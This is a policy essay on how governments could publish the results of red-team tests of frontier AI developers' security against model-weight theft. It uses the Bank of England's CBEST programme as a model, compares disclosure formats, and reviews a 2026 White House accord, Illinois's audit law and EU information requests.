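British financial regulators already publish technical lessons from tests on a limited group of companies. Since 2014, the Bank of England and two other regulators have run CBEST, a programme of simulated attacks on important banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructure such as payment systems. Specialists first work out who would plausibly attack a firm and how, and testers then imitate those attackers on the firm's live systems. In 2025 they most often imitated foreign states, organized criminals and malicious insiders, all of whom might also want an AI developer's model weights.

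The latest report, the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic*, covers 13 assessments and names no firm. The regulators sort the weaknesses into five areas: the set-up of computers and stored data, passwords and access rights, detection and response, the separation of networks, and staff awareness. For example, testers exploited passwords in spreadsheets and open file shares, and helpdesks that barely checked who was calling. The regulators describe a common method for each stage of an attack and suggest defences.

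The report contains very few numbers. The regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment, but they don't say how many firms had each weakness, how many noticed the testers or how many have finished their repairs. The result closest to a pass mark comes from a threat-intelligence review in which firms scored themselves above their targets in all four areas.

The Bank doesn't say in this report who receives each firm's full results. The firm needs them to plan its repairs, and the regulators must see at least the main findings because they combine them for publication. The public version is fairly recent. For the Bank of England's *2022 CBEST thematic findings*, the regulators wrote to the senior managers responsible for cybersecurity and did not publish the detailed appendix. *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023), by the law firm Linklaters,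 describes the 2023 report as a wider release of results that regulators had previously shared only with participating firms. In the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024), the regulators wrote that they wanted the whole UK financial sector to benefit.

Defenders at other firms can use this advice, but bank customers can't tell whether banks are getting safer. Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* quotes Carl Hunt, a consultant who finds it striking that many of the same weaknesses have lasted for years. Without published counts, nobody outside the programme can check whether those weaknesses have become less common.

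The regulators can publish so little partly because they also supervise the firms privately. In the 2025 report, for example, they warn that they will question firms that keep using the same testing company. No US agency supervises frontier AI developers in this way, so an American version of CBEST would put less pressure on companies to fix security weaknesses.

The wording would also need to change for a group as small as the frontier AI developers. The Bank writes about "firms" that had a certain weakness, which is fairly safe because the public doesn't know which 13 firms it tested. If a government tested five known developers and wrote that "some developers" kept storage keys in open folders, readers would conclude that at least two of the five had done so, and that each developer had at least a 40% chance of being one of them. The government could publish only the advice, but defenders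 take advice more seriously when they know that testers have exploited the weakness. If the programme also tested other kinds of company, the government could tell defenders this without pointing to a developer by writing "our testers have used this method successfully".

### Mixing developers with their suppliers

Pooling developers with other companies also lets the government publish a number. If it reported that its testers had breached 3 of 5 developers, readers would give each developer a 60% chance of having been breached. If it also tested 15 cloud, chip and data-centre companies and breached none of them, it could publish "3 of 20" instead, and a reader who suspected all 20 companies equally would give each developer a 15% chance.

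The developers are much better protected, but the reader no longer knows how secure AI developers are. "3 of 20" is consistent with anything from no breached developers to three. If every combination of three companies is equally likely, the probabilities are:

| Developers among the three breached companies | Probability |
|---|---|
| **None** | 40% |
| **One** | 46% |
| **Two** | 13% |
| **Three** | 1% |

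In this example, all three breached companies were AI developers. A reader who interpreted the accurate total sensibly would almost rule out that outcome, and would think it 40% likely that no developer had been breached. The total could therefore reassure a legislator even though most developers lost their weights in the test.

The 15 suppliers would also attract suspicion for failures that weren't theirs. If all 15 told their customers they had passed, and customers believed them, the total would in effect be 3 of 5 again.

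It may also be hard to find 15 suitable companies. Including cloud and chip companies alongside AI developers adds fewer new names than one might expect, because Google and Microsoft, which sell cloud computing, and Nvidia, which designs chips, also develop AI models.

A government could instead pool several years of tests on the same developers. Suppose it tested five developers once a year for four years, and its testers succeeded three times. The published figure, "3 of 20 tests", would cover only AI developers. But if the three successes were equally likely to fall in any of the 20 tests, each developer would have a 51% chance of having failed at least once. The public would learn more about developers from this pool than from the one that includes suppliers, but it would protect the developers much less.

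Pooling findings about developers with findings about their suppliers makes most sense when the public wants to know about all of these companies. A thief can copy model weights from a rented data centre as well as from the developer's own network, so it would be useful to know how many of the companies that store weights are vulnerable to this kind of theft. Including a chip designer that never handles another company's weights would make the pool larger but the count less informative.

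### One statement about every developer

A government might announce that "all five developers kept a team imitating a well-organized criminal group away from their model weights". The public would learn what kind of attack every developer had withstood, and none of the developers would object. The statement would not prove that they were safe from a foreign intelligence service, or from a criminal group with more time.

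If none of the five developers had met the standard, publishing that finding would reveal every developer's result, even if it named none of them.

If a government published the statement "Not all of the five met the standard," readers wouldn't know which developers had failed. If they had given each developer an independent 20% chance of failing, they would now give each about 30%. They could narrow down which had failed as developers that had passed showed that they had. The public also couldn't learn from the statement whether one developer had failed or four.

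The government couldn't solve this by publishing only good news. If it announced in 2027 and 2028 that every developer had passed, then made no announcement in 2029, readers would guess that at least one had failed. Officials would also be tempted to choose a standard that all five could meet. For the announcement to be meaningful, the government would have to publish the standard before the tests began, along with the number of developers that had agreed to take part, so that a developer that failed couldn't drop out unnoticed.

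### Naming companies after the repairs

If the government named companies, it might write, "Our testers reached Company X's model weights in March. The company fixed the faults, and a second attempt in November failed." Customers and legislators would learn most of what they want to know. The government could also tell defenders the method, but it would first have to check that other developers didn't have the same weakness.

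If the government waits for repairs before publishing, companies have a reason to repair slowly, because delay postpones the bad publicity. The government could set a deadline of, say, 18 months. After that it would publish the company's name and result even if some faults were unrepaired, but leave out how the testers got in.

Developers that can refuse this test probably would, at least if they expected to do badly. However, Anthropic did let METR publish some red-team findings that named Anthropic.

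A public notice would reveal less: "We tested Company X between March and May. It has since fixed all the serious faults we found." Readers wouldn't learn whether the testers had reached the weights. The mention of serious faults would also tell them little about how the company compares with other developers, because nearly every test may find some. CISA's red team took over the Windows domain in all five of its published cases.

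The sensitive part of the notice is whether the developer has fixed the faults. If the notices show that four developers have fixed theirs and a fifth hasn't, customers learn who is slow, but attackers learn where a weakness may still be open. Giving every developer the same period for repairs, perhaps a year, would reduce this danger and give them a reason to finish on time. Someone would also have to try the attack again before a fault counted as fixed. The Bank of England advises banks to assess whether a repair works, not just carry it out.

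The full report would go to the developer and the agency, and perhaps to a committee of legislators. An article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticizes the European Union's AI Act for not distinguishing between publishing information and giving it to a regulator in confidence. Publication can help competitors or let outsiders exploit a system, whereas a regulator has a legal duty to protect what it receives. A developer may therefore have good reason to keep a finding from the public but much less reason to keep it from the agency. The agency's copy would still need strong protection, because anyone who stole it would learn the weaknesses of several developers at once.

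### Comparing the formats

The ratings below are judgements. Only the first format has been used for years, and only in banking. The ratings for willingness are based on the assumption that developers can refuse a test.

| Format | Use to defenders | Assurance to the public | Risk of identification | Willingness to take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical lessons only** | High | Very low | Very low | High |
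| **Pooled results** | Low | Low, and possibly misleading | Low, unless suppliers clear themselves | Fairly high among developers, lower among suppliers |
| **Joint statement** | Very low | High if all pass | Harmless if all pass, complete if all fail | High only if developers expect everyone to pass |
| **Named results after repair** | Moderate to high | High | Certain | Low |
| **Private report and public notice** | Very low | Moderate | Participants are public, their results mostly hidden | Moderate |

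The hardest choice is between named results and a public notice. Named results are better for the public if every developer takes part, as they would have to if a law made tests compulsory. If developers can refuse, a notice is probably better, because a more informative format is no use when nobody volunteers for it.

The choice between pooled results and technical lessons is also close, since both protect developers fairly well. Technical lessons are better unless the pool includes only companies that store model weights. They are much more useful to defenders, and a pooled total can give the public a badly wrong impression of AI developers, even though including a number makes it seem more informative.

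A government could also publish both a public notice, listing who took part and whether they had made repairs, and technical lessons on what defenders should look for. It would have to keep the two separate, because readers would connect a notice naming one developer in May with new advice about storing model weights in June. Yearly lessons drawn from tests of many companies, as CBEST's are, would be harder to trace to a single developer.

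### Which existing measures could carry the results?

A White House accord, an Illinois law and the European Commission's requests for information, all from 2026, give outsiders some view of AI developers' security. None of them requires a government team to test a developer's network by attacking it, but the results of such a test could reach outsiders through any of them.

#### The White House accord

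On September 29, 2026, six companies signed an accord with four layers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sums them up as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, and bring in an outside auditor or evaluator to check them independently. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

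The accord doesn't commit the companies to publishing any of these reports, or even to giving them to the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore undergo very different examinations and both announce that they had passed an outside audit.

The accord's wording is also mainly about what models do. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), companies must monitor their models' abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and make sure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An auditor could check both without asking whether an intruder could copy the weights. A company could add a red-team assessment to the audit, but it would be free to share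 the result only with its board.

The accord doesn't seem to have gained a duty to publish since October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary dated October 26, describes a voluntary one-page agreement. Writing in *Schellman CEO* in November, Desai (2026) criticized the accord's independent assessments and asked who audits the auditors. Her company sells such audits and could gain from stricter rules, but the public does need to know who did the audit and how before relying on the result.

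The details could still change. The signatories plan to meet to agree on standards, and a new federal "Super Intelligence Force" is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February 2027. Either could propose that companies publish a notice of each audit, though neither is required to.

#### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois is the only one of the three to require companies to publish something about an outside examination. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, originally Senate Bill 315, applies to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. From January 1, 2028, each developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. It must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law and its own framework.

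Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must post a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report on its website. The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any important failures and explain how the auditor worked. The public will therefore see each named developer's result without a government having to publish it.

An audit result will show whether a developer has kept its promises, not how hard it is to break in. A developer that promised little could therefore pass more easily than one that promised a lot. If a developer promised a yearly red-team assessment in its framework, the auditor could check that the test had happened and that the developer had followed up on it, but the law doesn't require developers to make that promise.

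The developer may also redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to explain what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. Findings about model weights would probably be among the first it removes.

Even the state may not see the unredacted reports. The developer sends a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, who can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. The law exempts any unredacted reports they hold from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected the state to obtain some.

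From 2029 the agency must also send legislators and the governor a yearly report with anonymized totals of serious incidents. Because the group of developers is small, readers may be able to work out which company an incident involved, and the law makes this slightly easier by requiring the agency to publish a list of the large developers that have registered. Unauthorized access to model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so the totals may miss thefts of weights altogether, including by a spy who copies a model and uses it quietly.

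#### The European Commission's questions

In late August 2026, the European Commission sent AI companies its first formal requests for information under the AI Act. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the security questions cover how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and what they have done about those evaluators' recommendations. A public notice would need similar facts.

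The companies have to answer to the Commission, not to the public. The AI Act's confidentiality rule, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78* reproduces, requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information it obtains.

If the answers aren't good enough, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), developers may have to give the evaluators access to model weights and to the computers that run the model. This could reveal a good deal about security, but the purpose is to evaluate the model, and the regulation does not require publication of the results. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can disclose information that a company calls confidential if an overriding interest justifies it, but it must first give the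 company a week to object. The Commission describes private discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice", so most problems may never reach formal proceedings.

When the Commission sent its security questions to AI developers, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen did not specify which companies had received them, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. About six weeks later she named OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview and said that several Chinese companies had received requests too, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She put the number of recipients at about ten, TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported. The disclosure probably did little harm, because a request doesn't imply that a company has poor security. But it shows that a promise to keep participants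 secret would have to bind senior officials as well as the people who write the reports.

The Commission doesn't appear to have published any company's answers since then. The most recent account, Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2, 2026), presents the requests as a sign of what the Commission expects from developers. Under the current rules, the Commission could probably publish a short notice that a developer had answered the questions and acted on its evaluators' recommendations, since this would reveal few business secrets.
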